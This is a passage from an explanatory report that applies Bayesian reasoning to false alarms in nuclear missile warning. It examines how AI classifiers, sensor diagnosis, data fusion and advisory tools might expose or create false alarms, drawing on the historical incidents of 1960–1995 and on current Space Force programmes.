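| Two sensors; a tenth of each one's false alarms have a shared cause | 1 in a million | about 9,700 | 1% | 2% |
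| One sensor and an AI filter | 1 in a million | about 98,000 | 9% | 2% |
| One sensor in a crisis | 1 in a thousand | 990 | 50% | 1% |

### A second sensor, and a silent one

When two sensors err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Adding a second sensor as good as the first raises the chance that a warning is true from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent, because only about one harmless flash in a million would trigger both. This is the mathematical case for dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor to detect an attack before a warning is confirmed. The system also misses more real attacks under this rule, because a failure by either sensor prevents confirmation.

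Waiting for a second type of sensor to confirm an attack also takes time. Barrett and colleagues distinguish two American and Russian launch postures, or policies on when to fire. Launch-on-warning lets a leader decide whether to fire once either satellites or radars indicate an attack, while launch-under-attack requires both. For an attack on the United States by land-based missiles, they give a most likely decision time of about 20 minutes under launch-on-warning and 15 minutes under launch-under-attack. If a submarine fires from close to the coast, waiting for the second sensor leaves almost no time to decide.

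A sensor that detects nothing also provides evidence. The second sensor in the example would miss an attack only 1 per cent of the time, so if it detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100. When one sensor raises an alarm and the other detects nothing, the chance that an attack is under way is about one in 100,000. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were refuted this way. But the absence of a detection is not evidence when the sensor could not yet have seen the missile, as with the Soviet radars in the first minutes of the 1983 alarm.

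In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) modeled when an intelligence analyst should raise an alarm and tested the model on the weeks before Pearl Harbor. They concluded that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried a good deal of information, but that the Americans misinterpreted it at the time. A fleet that stops transmitting may be in port or hiding, so the value of the silence as evidence depends on how often fleets go silent for each reason.

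### When two sensors make the same mistake

Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, such as a fault in the computer that receives their data. Of a million harmless flashes, about 100 would then set off both sensors because of the shared cause, and about one more would do so by coincidence. The chance that a double alarm is true would drop from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

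Adding sensors does not help if they share the same weakness. If ten sensors were connected to the same faulty computer, the same 100 events would trigger false alarms in all of them, and the chance that an alarm from all ten was true would stay at about 1 per cent. In this example, the shared fault causes only a tenth of each sensor's false alarms but nearly all the double alarms. The other nine-tenths are independent, so an engineer who examined a sample of each sensor's false alarms might reasonably conclude that the two sensors had little in common.

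Swets and colleagues describe the related error of counting the same information twice, which doubles its apparent weight and distorts the estimate. For example, a commander who hears about an attack from a satellite report, an intelligence summary and a computer assessment has only one piece of evidence if the summary and the assessment both draw on the satellite report.

### What a filter could add

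An AI filter could examine each alarm from the single satellite and discard those that look false. If it removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the true ones, about ten false alarms remain for every million flashes instead of a thousand. About 9 per cent of the remaining alarms are then true.

That is a ninetyfold improvement and would save the staff a lot of work, but more than nine in ten of the remaining alarms would still be false. Misses would also roughly double, from 1 to 2 per cent. The extra misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because officers investigate the alarms they receive but never receive the ones the filter discards.

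These figures assume that the filter uses information the satellite's own alarm rule ignored, such as how the flash's brightness changes over time. A filter that only applied a stricter threshold to the same readings would discard many more true alarms along with the false ones. The performance of real filters has to be tested, but attacks are so rare that there are almost no real examples to test them on.

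### Why a crisis changes the answer

An alarm is more likely to be true when an attack is more likely to begin with. If the base rate rises to one in a thousand during a crisis, a single alarm from the unaided satellite is true about 50 per cent of the time. The crisis has multiplied the odds that the alarm is true by a thousand, about as much as an alarm from a second independent sensor would.

Staff can reasonably take the political situation into account, because a crisis changes the base rate used in Bayes' rule. But a crisis makes every alarm more believable, including one caused by a faulty chip, so it doesn't help staff check a particular alarm as a second sensor would. It may also make false alarms more frequent, because armed forces move more equipment and launch more test missiles. If the satellite's false-alarm rate rose tenfold during the crisis, the chance that an alarm was true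 would fall back to about 9 per cent.

Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the likelihood of attack. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so a tense period and a false alarm from one sensor could together have convinced NORAD that an attack was under way. In the invented example, that combination means only an even chance of a real attack, which most people would not call high confidence.

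Blair also reported that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. This reasoning can be sound if an enemy would disable sensors before striking. But if most failures have ordinary causes, NORAD would lose a way to check the alarm and count that loss as evidence that the alarm is real.

Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that both countries use the two-sensor rule in calm periods and the one-sensor rule in a crisis, though they acknowledge that the real postures are uncertain and debated. Marsh's earlier model, in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, supports the concern about a looser rule. In that model, accidental war was not very probable under launch-under-attack but significantly more likely if the United States adopted launch-on-warning.

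### How sure should a commander be before acting?

A probability does not determine what to do, because the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Someone who wants the lowest expected cost should follow this rule:

**act if the odds of attack exceed the cost of acting on a false alarm ÷ the cost of ignoring a true one**

If *p* is the probability of an attack, the expected harm from ignoring the alarm is *p* times the harm from ignoring a true alarm. The expected harm from acting is (1 − *p*) times the harm from acting on a false one. Acting is better when the first product is larger, and rearranging that inequality gives the rule. The harm from ignoring a true alarm includes only what acting would have prevented.

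Swets and colleagues give an equivalent formula for setting the threshold, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. The threshold rises as the event becomes rarer, so that an alarm requires stronger evidence, and falls as a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm.

A warship detects an object approaching fast. If it is a missile, it may sink the ship unless the captain shoots it down. A mistaken shot wastes an interceptor if the only other possibility is an unmanned drone. If losing the ship would be 2,000 times worse than wasting the interceptor, the captain should fire at any odds better than one to 2,000, so even an alarm with a 0.1 per cent chance of being true would justify a shot. But if the same radar reading could instead come from an airliner carrying about as many people as the ship, a mistaken shot would be about as bad as losing the ship, and the captain should fire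 only if an attack is more likely than not.

For nuclear retaliation, by contrast, acting on a false alarm is worse than ignoring a true one, because it would start a nuclear war. Retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight, so ignoring a true alarm would lose only what an early launch could save, chiefly the weapons that the attack would destroy in their silos. Many of a country's submarines would survive in any case. If launching by mistake is 100 times worse than waiting by mistake, a leader needs odds of 100 to one that the attack is real, or about 99 per cent certainty, before launching.

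When two independent sensors both raise an alarm in peacetime, the odds that the attack is real are only about even, far below this standard. In a crisis the probability would be 99.9 per cent, which meets the standard. But if a tenth of the sensors' false alarms had a shared cause, the crisis figure would be about 91 per cent, which is too low. A fault in a shared computer could therefore determine whether the evidence justified a launch.

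The ratio of 100 is invented, and people who fear a surprise attack would choose a lower one. Both countries developed the ability to launch early because they worried that a first strike would wreck their forces and the means of commanding them. A leader who believed that waiting would remove any chance to respond might accept much weaker evidence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that American policy lets a president decide to launch before anyone has conclusively established that the warning is real.

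Standley and colleagues applied the cost rule to NATO, measuring costs in deaths. They concluded that no achievable false-alarm rate could justify launching on warning if the resulting retaliation were unlimited in scale. If satellites could confirm that an attack was limited, for example to ten missiles that could each kill up to a million people, they found that launching might be rational with a likelihood ratio of only about six. Their formula implies, however, that this figure applies when a mistaken launch would cause somewhat under 100,000 deaths, which seems far too low for a nuclear strike on a country able to strike back.

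Commanders also have options other than firing or doing nothing. Standley and colleagues discuss bombers, which can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. A mistaken take-off does much less harm than a mistaken missile launch, so weaker evidence can justify it, although the other side might see the bombers and react. Swets and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds, each for a different response. Waiting is another option, and Blum and Paté-Cornell include it in their model. The analyst compares what further signals might reveal with the time that the response needs, because information that arrives too late to use is worthless.

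### What a human reviewer contributes

The same arithmetic applies to a person in the warning chain. Suppose an officer sees only a message that the computer has detected an attack, and always endorses it. The officer would endorse a false alarm as readily as a true one, so the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of one and leaves the odds of an attack unchanged. But the next person up the chain may take it as confirmation.

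Making the officer more sceptical does not solve this. An officer who rejected half the alarms without being able to tell which were false would also reject about half of the true ones, and the remaining alarms would be no more reliable than before.

A reviewer adds evidence by examining something the computer did not use, or by interpreting the same data without repeating the computer's errors. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists who studied the images and had the computer's estimates were slightly more accurate than the estimates alone. Swets and colleagues also recount a story psychologists tell about prediction rules, in which a rule gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema tomorrow, but a colleague knows that he has just broken his leg. Petrov's reasoning about the size of an American attack similarly added evidence that further analysis of the satellite's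 output could not have supplied.

An officer without new evidence can still usefully judge the consequences of a response, or delay it until a radar has had time to detect an attack, but neither changes how likely the original alarm is to be true.

### Nobody knows the base rate

Engineers can estimate parts of the likelihood ratio by testing sensors on real launches and counting false alarms. They can't estimate the base rate of nuclear attack this way, because no country has suffered a nuclear missile attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats the sensor warnings of American nuclear forces as imperfect evidence and acknowledges that the probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence. If the base rate in the invented example were one in a billion instead of one in a million, a single alarm would have about a one in a million chance of being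 true.

Standley and colleagues derived a base rate from wars between 1816 and 2007. They estimated a 31 per cent chance of a war between states in any year, and multiplied it by the share of participants who were defending and the share of wars that involved countries now in NATO. This gave an 8.8 per cent chance each year that someone would attack NATO, which they then adjusted for how deadly past wars had been. Most of those wars predate nuclear weapons. The estimate also covers a whole year, whereas an alarm concerns the next half-hour. Spread evenly over a year, 8.8 per cent comes to about one in 200,000 for any given half-hour, without allowing for how rare nuclear attacks are among wars.

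Data on how leaders would respond are just as scarce. Barrett and colleagues needed the probability that leaders would launch after a mistaken high-level warning in a crisis. They found no historical case that applied, so they treated every value from zero to one as equally likely.

The calculation can still be reversed to find how likely an attack must have seemed beforehand for a launch to be justified. Suppose a mistaken launch is 100 times worse than mistakenly waiting. Alarms from two independent sensors then justify a launch only if the leader had put the chance of attack above one in 10,000 before either alarm sounded. If a tenth of the sensors' false alarms have a shared cause, that threshold rises to one in 100.

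## Can AI recognise a false alarm?

AI can distinguish many harmless detections from real launches, at least in archived data. Recognising a false warning of attack is harder because no sensor has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, whereas launches happen every day and give developers training examples. Engineers and analysts have proposed four ways for software to help.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | When it fails |
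|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | A track's speed, shape, altitude and infrared brightness | A score for how closely it resembles a launch | The missile is new, or the launch is real but harmless |
| Sensor diagnosis | A sensor's present and past readings | A flag that the sensor is unreliable | The fault produces ordinary readings, or an attack produces odd ones |
| Cross-checking | The alarm, and what every other sensor shows | A revised probability of attack | The sensors share a fault, or the attack is of an unexpected kind |
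| Advising | The alarm, records of past false alarms, political information | An argument that the alert is false | Nobody can test it on a real attack |

### Matching a signal to known launches

A distant missile appears in an infrared satellite's images as little more than a bright point. Software links the points from successive observations into a track. A classifier then measures features of the track and compares them with those of past tracks that analysts have labelled real or false. It produces a score, and the system labels the new track according to whether the score passes a threshold.

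Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that software could also use location, by comparing the infrared signature with those of earlier launches from the same place. A mismatch would be evidence of a false alarm, but a genuine launch from a new site, or from a submarine in waters where no one had fired before, would also fail to match.

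The main public example is the Northrop Grumman software for reducing false missile tracks. It began in a 2022 competition that the Space Force held for its staff. Anita McCorvey, a civil servant whose team maintains the missile-warning satellites' systems, won $3 million to develop the idea. *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition* (Kane), the announcement of the award, compared it to a spam filter.

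*Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real events. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, a marketing page, puts the reduction at 70 per cent, and neither source explains the difference.

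The Space Force's figures are also hard to reconcile with older ones. If only one in 1,201 of the 6,500 monthly events is real, there are five or six real events a month, yet Hayes cited six to 20 launches in a single uneventful shift at Buckley. Perhaps the 1,200 false alarms include detections that somebody discards before they count as potential events.

An 80 per cent cut would reduce the false alarms for each real event from 1,200 to 240. The chance that a remaining track is real would rise from about 0.08 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Passing the filter multiplies the odds that a track is real by five (its likelihood ratio), compared with 990 for an alarm from the second sensor in the invented satellite example. The filter could spare operators much work, but a track that passed it would still need other evidence.

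The other half of the claim is that the method discarded no real events. How much this shows depends on how many of the study's tracks were real, which Sodders does not report. If the 100,000 tracks had the same mix as the Space Force's monthly traffic, only about 83 were real, and software that missed 3.5 per cent of real tracks would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching them all. If half the tracks were real, software that missed even one in 10,000 of them would almost certainly have discarded at least one. The result would also be weaker evidence if the developers tested the software on the tracks they used to train it, because a classifier usually does better on examples it has already processed.

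There appears to be no published error rate for AI in an operational missile-warning system, and this study is the nearest substitute. It measured whether software could recognise missiles, but not whether it could recognise an attack.

Descriptions of the finished product also differ on whether the software would withhold doubtful tracks from operators or only label them. Sodders writes that it would reduce the number of false events "presented to operators". But John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military electronics, that the system would show an operator the tracks it flagged as doubtful and leave the decision to the operator. Labelling tracks saves less labour than withholding them, but it lets the operator disagree with the software.

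The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by March 2025, and Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use would start that year. Neither the Space Force nor the company appears to have publicly confirmed that this happened.

The Space Force has been replacing the ground system that processes the satellites' data. A squadron at Buckley accepted the processing software for the new system, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), on 23 September 2025, according to Space Operations Command. The developer, SciTec (2025), claims that machine learning "throughout the stack" makes the system much more sensitive, so it can detect fainter threats sooner and track them for longer. An officer quoted by Space Systems Command, which manages the programme, expects more accurate messages. None of the three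 organisations gives a false-alarm rate.

More sensitive sensors may bring back the problem that the Northrop Grumman software was meant to solve. Stengel told C4ISRNET that they produce more false tracks. If a new sensor produced five times as many, an 80 per cent cut would leave operators with the same number as before.

A classifier also needs new examples whenever the missiles or the satellites change. Stengel said that developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios. The US Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a 1970s design (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*), and is preparing a new generation. Northrop Grumman based its method on archived tracks from the Space-Based Infrared System, and satellites in other orbits with other detectors may record the same launch differently.

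### Detecting a faulty sensor

Software can check the instrument that reported a missile. Agahi points to programs that search sensor readings for unusual patterns, which may indicate a malfunction or unreliable data. This approach is appealing because technical failures caused several of the historical alarms.

One way to detect a faulty sensor is to predict its reading from its own history and its neighbours' readings, then measure how far the actual reading differs. Suppose one element of a satellite's detector sticks at a high value. When the satellite shifts its aim slightly, the image of a real fire or rocket moves to a different element, but the false bright spot stays on the stuck one. Software could detect this within a few observations and flag the element as faulty.

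The flag should then return the estimated odds of an attack to what they were before the alarm, because a reading from a broken sensor is about as likely during an attack as at any other time. It should not lower them further, because the sensor might have broken on the day of a real attack.

The method has trouble with faults that look normal. In June 1980 the faulty chip wrote plausible digits into correctly formatted messages, and each message alone might have passed as ordinary. It is more dangerous for the software to mistake a real attack for a malfunction. An attack would produce readings unlike anything in the sensor's history, such as hundreds of hot plumes at once, and software that treats every departure from the normal pattern as a malfunction could flag a healthy sensor during the attack. To separate malfunctions from attacks, developers need examples of both, but Hruby and Miller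 note that data on failures of early-warning systems are, fortunately, scarce.

New satellites make the problem more pressing because they have no long record of normal behaviour. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building a network of 154 small satellites to warn of missiles and relay data, and had 42 in orbit by early 2026. Bloomberg obtained an unreleased Space Force report from January 2026 that warned of a "high probability" that critical defects would come to light only after launch. The report blamed a strategy that put delivery ahead of assured performance, according to the Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*. The agency says it paused launches in 2025 partly to deal with such concerns.

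### Checking what a real attack would produce

A real attack should register on several sensors in a predictable order, first on satellites and then on radars. Software could calculate which sensors should have detected something by now if an alarm were true, and compare that with what they show. Hruby and Miller describe combining satellite readings with intelligence and data from other sensors to support, question or refute a suspected launch.

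How strongly a sensor's silence suggests a false alarm depends on timing. In a crisis, an alarm from the invented satellite leaves an even chance that an attack is under way. Suppose a radar has no chance of detecting the missiles by three minutes, a 50 per cent chance by nine minutes and a 99 per cent chance by 13 minutes, and that it rarely reports missiles that are not there.

| Minutes after launch | Chance the radar would have detected a real attack | Chance of attack if it shows nothing |
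|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 50% |
| 9 | 50% | 33% |
| 13 | 99% | 1% |

An experienced officer knows roughly how this works, but software could do the calculation for every sensor and every reported missile, second by second, and allow for a radar that was out of service that morning. That would be a real improvement on a rule based only on whether two sensors agree.

The calculation will be unreliable if it assumes the wrong kind of attack. Hypersonic gliders fly lower than ballistic missiles and can manoeuvre, and Hruby and Miller point out that ground radars will detect them later in their flight. A program that expected an ordinary ballistic arc would start counting the lack of a radar detection as evidence against an attack too early. The calculation also would not reveal a shared fault that made several sensors' readings agree.

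The Space Force intends to do some of this cross-checking within FORGE. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* describes plans to add data from ground-based early-warning radars, so that operators can compare a satellite detection with a radar track in the same system. The Space Force expects that by early 2027 FORGE will support the squadron that provides round-the-clock missile warning. Combining the data makes comparison easier, but it also sends all of it through common software. A cautious design would keep a separate path for staff to see each sensor's own data, as the command posts could in 1980.

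### The Pentagon's call for a synthesis engine

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave companies until 24 September 2026 to propose AI software for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The software would combine video, satellite images, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports into one account of space and missile threats.

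The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* requires software that displays new data within five seconds of its arrival, and preferably within two. Outputs must include transparent reasoning, a confidence score and a record of where each piece of information came from. Alerts must suit an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated process. One set of outputs would go to people and another directly to command-and-control software.

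A record of where each report came from could keep software from counting the same evidence twice when it combines sources. If an intelligence summary repeats a satellite report, software or an analyst could use the record to trace both to one satellite.

Confidence scores are harder to trust. A score is useful if it is calibrated, which means that of 100 alerts scored at 90 per cent, about 90 prove to be real. Engineers could check this for launches by waiting to see what each track turned out to be, but they could not check it for nuclear attacks. A score of 90 per cent might therefore have a sound basis if it means "this is a missile" and almost none if it means "this is an attack", so the display would need to show which it means.

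The requirements include a figure for speed but none for false alarms or misses. Companies must document their models and test data so that the government can evaluate them. Benchmark results that show better accuracy than existing systems, and a demonstrated ability to test models on representative cases, would help a proposal stand out, but the call does not list them among the things a compelling proposal must have. The military may set error limits later, or in classified documents. The call shows what the Pentagon wants to buy, but it is not evidence that anyone can supply it.

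Military Times reports that Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026 to add AI to air and missile defence, and that BAE has partnered with Scale AI on similar work. It reports no test results from either partnership.

### An adviser that argues for restraint

In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, published in War on the Rocks, the policy scholar Sankaran (2019) proposed giving leaders a program that could argue that no nuclear launch was happening, even when everyone around them feared one. He described two kinds of stress on decision-makers. The first comes from having too much information and too little time, and existing warning systems already relieve much of it. The second is the fear of causing mass death by mistake. He wanted developers to work on the second kind because he expected AI to bring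 only incremental improvements in speed and data quality.

Sankaran's case rests partly on a complaint by the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the existing system leaves a leader "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". An AI adviser assigned to look for other explanations would give the leader something to weigh against that claim. Sankaran suggested training it on past false alerts and system failures.

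He did not describe a design, but one version might compare the new alert with old ones and find, for instance, that only one kind of sensor had reported missiles, that the Sun was directly behind the supposed launch site, and that engineers had changed the software that morning. It would then give its best alternative explanation and a check that could confirm or refute it. Staff could use a specific suggestion such as "look at the angle of the Sun" even if nobody knew how reliable the adviser was.

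An AI adviser's weak point is its training data. Past nuclear alerts include false alarms but no attacks, so a program that called every alert false would get every example right. Developers would have to add simulated attacks, and the adviser would then learn to distinguish real false alarms from attacks as developers imagine them. The leader also needs to know how often the adviser would mistake a real attack for a false alarm. An adviser that argued for a false alarm every time would be no more useful than an officer who endorses every warning.

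A further difficulty is that a warning can be accurate even when acting on it would be a mistake, as one of Sankaran's own examples shows. In 1983 Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force general, chose not to raise his forces' readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, despite signs that parts of the Soviet armed forces were going on unusual alert. Sankaran treats this, like Petrov's decision, as a refusal to act on a nuclear alert. But the declassified report he quotes describes the Soviet activity as real. Perroots was right to hold back, but an adviser that told him the evidence was false would have been wrong. He needed someone to question whether raising readiness was the right response.

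### Would the software have exposed the five historical alarms?

Nobody appears to have run such software on the records of the five best-known false alarms. The answers below are therefore inferences from the historical accounts, not findings, and they benefit from hindsight because it is easy to choose the right check once the error is known.

| Alarm | What would have exposed the error | Would the software have had it? | Would simpler means have worked? |
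|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, the Moon | The true distance of the echo, or the Moon's position | Only if engineers had foreseen echoes from the Moon | Yes, a fixed rule |
| 1979, the simulation | Sensor feeds that showed nothing; a label on the test data | Yes, if it took data directly from the sensors | Yes, a separate test computer |
| 1980, the chip | A comparison of outgoing messages with the sensor data | Yes at the receiving end; not if it examined only tracks | Yes, an ordinary message check |
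| 1983, sunlight | The Sun's position; a view from another angle | Possibly, but the satellites were new and the alignment rare | Yes, a second satellite |
| 1995, the research rocket | Norway's notice of the launch | Only if someone had entered the notice | Yes, a message to the radar crews |

The radar at Thule was new in 1960, so there was no archive of Moon echoes to train a classifier on. Engineers would have had to think of the Moon before they could add its echoes to the training data, and by then they could have written a rule to exclude them. There was also little other data to check the radar against, because the United States did not yet have infrared warning satellites in service. A program with access to the news might have flagged that Khrushchev was in New York, as Slemon is supposed to have done.

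Matching would have made the 1979 alarm worse, because a good classifier would probably have given such a realistic simulation a high score. Cross-checking could have exposed the false alarm quickly, but only with data straight from the satellites and radars. A program fed by the same computers as the live display would have analysed the same simulated attack. Provenance would have been the most direct remedy, because a tag identifying the messages as test data would have shown at once that the alarm was false, provided the tag survived whatever fault sent the messages to the live system.

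The fault in 1980 arose after NORAD had finished its analysis. A classifier checking satellite tracks would have correctly found no missiles while the failed chip kept sending false numbers to other commands. Software at Strategic Air Command might have detected that the counts followed no sensible pattern and that the direct feeds were empty. Duty officers noticed both within two or three minutes. NORAD's remedy was a program that compared what went into each message with what came out, which needed no machine learning.

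The 1983 alarm is the best case for AI. Reflected sunlight and a burning rocket may be equally bright for a moment, but a rocket climbs along a track, and software can calculate from the date and time whether the Sun could dazzle a particular satellite. A classifier trained on many examples of glare might have rejected the first "missile" before Petrov heard the siren. But the satellites had been in service for so short a time that the archive might not have included glare of this kind. Petrov also reasoned that a real attack would involve more missiles, but this would have been a poor rule to program because it would have supported the false alarm of 1979, which showed a large attack.

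In 1995 every sensor-based method would have confirmed the radar crews' detection, because the rocket was real and the radar was working. Software might have predicted the rocket's path a little sooner than the officers did. But the decisive fact was in a diplomatic message, and a program could have matched that message to the launch only if someone had connected the program to the office that received it. With such a connection, Russian officials could also have told the radar crews themselves.

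On this reasoning, the kinds of software now under development would have had a fair chance of catching the errors of 1979, 1980 and 1983. Officers with access to the direct sensor data caught the first two anyway, so the software would have saved a few minutes. Those minutes might still have mattered, because aircraft took off while NORAD was checking the 1979 warning.

### Does better detection buy time?

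People who favour AI in early warning often argue that more accurate and timely detection could give leaders longer to consider a response. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises this argument while reviewing the wider debate, and attributes the view that AI can have stabilising effects to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) and to Cox and Williams (2021). Hruby and Miller reason similarly that the sooner staff can compare infrared and radar signals, the more time leaders have left, though they add that speed must not come at the expense of accuracy. A paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) argues that NC3 modernisation must include AI as well as new hardware and software.

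The possible gain depends on which delay the software removes. If it had cut the eight-minute assessment of 1979 to one minute, it would have given a president seven more minutes, which is substantial when a missile's flight lasts about half an hour. The three seconds between the Defense Innovation Unit's five-second limit and its two-second goal would not help a president, but they matter to a crew trying to shoot down an intercontinental missile, which travels about 20 kilometres in that time.

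Some of the delay is physical, because staff must wait ten minutes or more for ground radars to confirm a satellite warning, however fast their computers are. Hruby and Miller suggest that different types of sensor in space could confirm each other's warnings without waiting for the radars. The time saved would come mainly from new satellites, although AI might be needed to process their data.

Leaders may not get all the time that faster software saves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* calls the speed of processing, confirming and distributing data one of the biggest hurdles in missile warning. It also quotes Lieutenant General David Miller, then head of Space Operations Command, as saying that the armed forces now want "missile warning, tracking, and targeting". Commanders could use faster data to give a president longer to think, or to fire sooner.

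Sceptics, including Agahi, reply that detecting a launch does not reveal its purpose. The launches from the Kuriles in 1980 and from Norway in 1995 support their argument. A missile's track can show roughly where it is going, but not what its warhead contains or what the government that fired it intends.

This reply narrows the optimists' argument but does not refute it. If software quickly ruled out false alarms caused by sunlight, faulty chips and stray test data, officers would have more time to assess real launches. Software could also give them relevant facts, such as a launch notice or the positions of other forces, even if it could not judge intentions. The argument fails only if officials assume that a confident detection of a launch also shows that it is an attack.

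It also depends on whether someone must review the warning before it reaches leaders. In the Russian system, as Hruby and Miller describe it, an automated warning goes straight to the leadership, while the duty operator reports through a separate channel and may argue against passing on a suspected error. If software sped up only the automated warning, a false alarm would reach Russia's leaders sooner, and the operator would have less time to object before it arrived.

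## How can AI create a false alarm?

Software can raise a false alarm even when every sensor is working. A classifier may receive a signal unlike any in its training data, or assign high confidence to a doubtful answer. Fusion software may count one error several times, and any program may mistake an exercise for a real event or an old record for a current one. A language model may make a claim that appears in none of its sources. People make these mistakes too, but software can make them more often, and its output may look finished before anyone has checked it.

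### Unfamiliar signals

A classifier learns to separate the kinds of examples its developers supplied. If its only labels are "launch" and "harmless", it will give one of them to every signal, including kinds of signal its developers never imagined.

The score can even rise as the signal becomes stranger. Many classifiers add up weighted measurements to get a number, *z*, and turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

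**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))**

Suppose a simple classifier measures only brightness. In its training data, harmless flashes have a brightness of about 2 and launches about 6, and training has set *z* to twice the brightness minus 8. A flash of brightness 4 scores 50 per cent, and one of brightness 6 scores 98 per cent. A flash of brightness 12, twice that of a typical launch, scores more than 99.9999 per cent. The training data provide no evidence about flashes that bright, which might come from a meteor or a badly adjusted detector, so the formula is only extending the pattern found in dimmer ones.

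Real classifiers use many more measurements but can make the same kind of error. Developers can add a test that measures how far a signal is from the training examples, so that the software marks distant signals as "unfamiliar" instead of choosing a label. This works well when nearly all unfamiliar signals are harmless. In nuclear warning, a real attack would be unfamiliar too, so the flag gives officers a reason to look more closely but doesn't indicate whether the signal is an attack or a false alarm.

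Developers have to train classifiers on simulated attacks because they lack real ones, and a simulation contains traces of the program that generated it. If the simulated infrared images have slightly less noise than the real images of harmless events, a classifier can do well in tests by learning that a clean image means an attack. It might then raise false alarms when a new satellite with a better detector starts sending cleaner images. Further tests on images from the same simulator would not expose the mistake, because those images would contain the same clue.

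A simulated attack also reflects its planners' idea of how a war would begin. They might expect troop movements, then radio silence, then many launches within a few minutes. Armed forces rehearse similar sequences in exercises, so software trained to detect that pattern could rate a large exercise as very likely to be an attack.

### Scores that are too high

A classifier's score of 99 per cent for an attack may be correct for the training data but far too high in use. Developers often train a classifier on similar numbers of positive and negative examples, because one trained on a single attack among a million harmless events could be right almost every time by never raising an alarm. If half of all signals are attacks, as in a balanced training set, a score of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to one. If only one signal in a million is an attack, the same evidence gives odds of about 99 to a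 million, or a probability of about 0.01 per cent.

Engineers can correct the score by replacing the base rate in the training data with the real one. But nobody knows the real base rate for a nuclear attack, and an operator who sees "99%" on a screen can't tell whether anyone has corrected the score.

Neural networks can also be overconfident about familiar kinds of signal. During training, a network incurs a penalty whenever it gives the correct label less than full confidence. Once it labels every training example correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by raising its confidence in those labels. It is then similarly confident about new signals, including some that it labels wrongly.

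An overconfident score matters most near the point where a commander would act. In the earlier hypothetical example, a leader needed to be about 99 per cent certain before launching missiles. If alerts scored at 99 per cent are right only 90 per cent of the time, the true odds are nine to one instead of 99 to one, which is too low to justify a launch.

Choosing the highest scores makes the problem worse. If software scored every potential missile event that the Space Force tracks in a month and showed an officer the top ten, those ten would include events that really resembled launches and events whose scores happened to be too high. The top scores would tend to be inflated even if errors cancelled out over the whole month.

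When a language model writes "highly likely" or "95 per cent", it generates those words in the same way as the rest of its text, and it may not have calculated how often similar claims turn out to be true. An officer used to confidence ratings from a radar station might give the model's stated confidence the same weight.

### One error, several reports

Suppose a radar sends a false track to one command post, which shares it with two others. Fusion software at headquarters receives the track from all three posts and counts it as three reports. If one of the other posts sends its picture back to the first, the first post may treat its own error as confirmation. Engineers who design tracking networks call this loop "data incest". It makes the combined warning appear far more probable than it is, for the same reason that a fault shared by several sensors does.

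Older systems, such as the program that deletes duplicate messages on the American warning network, could remove many copies because the copies matched. That method fails if a language model has rewritten one of the copies. A satellite report of "one object, origin uncertain" might become "a possible missile launch" in one summary and "a single unidentified threat" in another. A simple program or a tired officer might not identify both as reports of the same detection.

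Two programs can make the same error without exchanging data. If two companies train classifiers on an archive that mislabels a type of solar glare as a launch, both classifiers are likely to repeat the mistake. Chatbots can share errors too. A former senior American official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. If so, analysts in two agencies could consult tools with different names and get the same wrong answer from the same underlying model.

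Fusion software can also weaken a second sensor's evidence by directing it where to look. A radar that searches one small patch of sky for an expected object can use a lower detection threshold there, which helps it find faint missiles but lets through more noise. Suppose noise triggers a detection in one of a million routine looks but in one of 100 prompted looks at the patch, and the radar detects a real missile 99 per cent of the time either way. A routine detection multiplies the odds of a missile by about a million, but a prompted one multiplies them by only about 100. Software that gives a prompted detection the same weight as a routine one overstates its evidence by a factor of 10,000.

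### Exercises and old records

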